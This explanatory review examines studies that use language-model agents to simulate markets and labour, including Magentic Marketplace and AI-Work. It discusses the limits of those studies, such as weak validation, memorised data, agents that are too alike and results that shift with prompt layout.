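### AI agents as buyers and sellers

When a language model plays an AI agent, researchers can test how that model trades without asking whether it resembles a person. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, did this for Microsoft with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer has an AI assistant that searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their AI agents, receives offers and pays. The customer's gain is

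U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, and F is 1 if the order meets every wish and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants tacos that cost $12 on average, at a place with live music. Paying $11 for them at such a place is worth 24 − 11 = $13, but at a place without music the customer loses the whole $11.

When the program gave assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. Gains were lower when the assistants had to search for themselves, and lower still when the searches returned longer lists. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

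The assistants also accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. According to the abstract, all models show this bias, and it makes speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Bansal and colleagues infer that businesses would compete on speed instead of quality, but that follows only if assistants pass over better offers that come later. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers here were too, a customer lost nothing by taking the first.

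The customers and businesses are invented, and they do not learn from experience. A restaurant cannot lower its prices after a bad day, and a bad meal does not affect a customer's later choices. The researchers propose adding such effects in future work. The behaviour was also found in particular models from 2025, and a company that replaces its assistant's model may remove the bias or introduce a new one.

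Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a market in which AI agents are the workers. Their simulation, AI-Work, resembles an online platform for freelancers. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains, which closes a tenth of the gap between its skill and the maximum. Its skill is hidden, but its reputation is public. Clients are a formula, which in the main experiments ranks each bid, apart from some random noise, by

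score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for the client's full budget therefore ties with one with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 65% of it, since (0.6 ÷ 0.8)^1.5 ≈ 0.65.

Eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies over 100 rounds. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15% of the market with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. The fixed strategies took 7.1% and 5.2%, and one language model, Llama 4 Maverick, did worse than both with 3.7%.

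The platform's rules also changed the outcome. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another, and late in the run the average winning bid was 61% of the budget instead of 71%. Paying by quality instead of a flat fee raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66. Both effects had the same direction in every market variant the team tried, including other scoring formulas and other ways of updating reputations.

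This is a more thorough sensitivity analysis than most of the fleet studies had, but it varies only things already in the model. The jobs come from a fixed catalogue, and no human workers compete for them. In the main experiments the agents don't do the jobs. Instead, the program draws the quality of their work from their skill score, so GPT-5 and Llama 4 could differ in how they bid but not in how well they worked. Chiu and colleagues call AI-Work a testbed, "not a predictive model of real labor markets".

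### What a match can hide

Language-model simulations often look convincing because the agents talk like people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such simulations of human behaviour. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective validation, such as a person's opinion that the agents were believable, or a loose resemblance to a known social pattern. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the agents. Most of the studies relied on a single run, and according to the review none did the sensitivity analysis that such a model needs.

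Simulations can also pass tests that have little to do with their purpose. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulated social media, which researchers build to find out how a platform's algorithm affects its users. Researchers often check whether the posts read like real ones, but the timing and strength of users' reactions to one another matter more for that purpose. Larooij and Törnberg describe one simulation in which an early like or dislike swayed later agents more than it swayed real people.

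Matching economy-wide patterns can be just as uninformative. Before using language models, Chiu and colleagues ran AI-Work with 100 agents that acted at random. Unemployment and job vacancies still moved in opposite directions, as they do in real economies, and output fell as unemployment rose, in roughly the usual proportion. The team reasonably took this as a sign that the market's mechanics were coherent. But researchers often use the same two patterns to validate agent-based models of the economy. If random agents can produce them, they are not evidence that the agents in a simulation with language models behave realistically.

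A simulation may also match real data because the language model memorised them. GPT-3.5's training text may have included accounts of the winter that the New York simulation tried to reproduce, which Chopra and colleagues list as a limitation. Horton and colleagues argue that memorising a principle is useful if the model can apply it to new cases, as a good student does. Simulations of AI workers have a different problem. Little has been written about how people behave once AI can do most of their job, but much has been written predicting it, including headlines such as "AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". A language model playing a worried clerk may be repeating those predictions.

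Simulated people also tend to be too alike. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most of the studies in a recent review that measured variation among simulated people found less of it than in real populations. In Horton and colleagues' shovel experiment, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of the combinations of price and political view.

Too little variety among simulated people or firms can change a result even when the average is right. Suppose 100 commuters will wait ten minutes for a shared car on average, with limits spread evenly from five minutes to fifteen. If the wait rises from nine minutes to eleven, the number who give up rises from 40 to 60. If every commuter's limit is exactly ten minutes, the number rises from zero to 100. For the same reason, a simulated economy in which every firm has nearly the same view of when AI is good enough would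 produce sudden waves of layoffs.

The way a prompt is written can matter more than anything the researcher meant to study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. They told each agent that it was strategic and wanted the highest payoff, and wrote this as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the layout moved the rate of cooperation over ten rounds by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but by one point in another model. They ran each version 30 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A modeller who tried only one layout would have seen 30 similar runs and might have concluded that the result was reliable.

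When AI agents in a simulation stand for real AI agents, their prompts are part of what the simulation represents, because companies will write prompts for real agents too. Chiu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that made it assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead. With this prompt, its average market share was 14.3%, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% with two standard prompts. Any forecast from such a simulated market therefore includes an assumption about which prompts companies will use.

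### Uses that survive the criticism

Hand-written rules are also guesses, and a language model at least draws on records of what people have said and done. Horton and colleagues add that economists distrust ordinary simulations because the researcher programs the agents and then reports what they do. Nobody fully controls a language model's answers, so they can surprise the researcher. Agents based on a language model can also react to a new policy, whereas agents with fixed rules keep behaving as before. Rerunning the experiments costs a few dollars, and the team publishes its code so that others can look for prompts that overturn the results.

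Some of these advantages also make a simulation harder to interpret. Schelling's model of housing persuades people because anyone can follow how mild preferences lead to separate neighbourhoods. If a language model chose for each household, the same pattern might appear because the model was trained on text about segregated cities, and the simulation would not show whether that or the mild preferences had caused it. Larooij and Törnberg make the general objection that a thought experiment explains something only if people can understand its parts, and that nobody yet understands language models well enough.

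*Position* takes a middle view, treating such simulation as a complement to other methods. It recommends simulated agents for representing workers and firms with different skills and beliefs, and for exploring conditions that have not yet occurred and so have no data. It also warns that the results may reflect quirks of the language model and the prompt instead of the population. It cites the New York simulation as an example and describes it as validated against census and labour statistics. Although it is a careful paper by a specialist, it does not mention that the correlation was positive in only three of the five boroughs, much as the headlines about Lisbon left out a condition.

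How much checking a simulation needs depends on how its results will be used. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to generate a hypothesis should show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or language model. Researchers who want to explain why something happens should also vary the agents' memory, how they interact and their environment. A recommendation to a government needs the most checking, because officials may mistake a simulated effect for a prediction. By this standard, the hiring experiment with 43 language models is a good source of hypotheses about minimum wages, but governments would need stronger evidence to set one.

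*Position* also proposes competitions in which teams forecast real outcomes, such as employment in each occupation, and are scored as the figures come in. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so if an event does not occur, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a better forecast of 60% scores 0.36. Competitions would remove the problem of memory, since no training text contains next year's employment figures. They would be slow, because some effects of AI on work take years to appear and statistical agencies revise their numbers.

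Questions about markets of AI agents could be answered faster, because platforms where such agents offer their work already exist, including ClawGig and BountyBook, which Chiu and colleagues cite. A platform could publish the winning prices for half of its job categories, hide them for the rest, and compare the bids after a few weeks. In AI-Work, publishing winning prices lowered winning bids by about a seventh.
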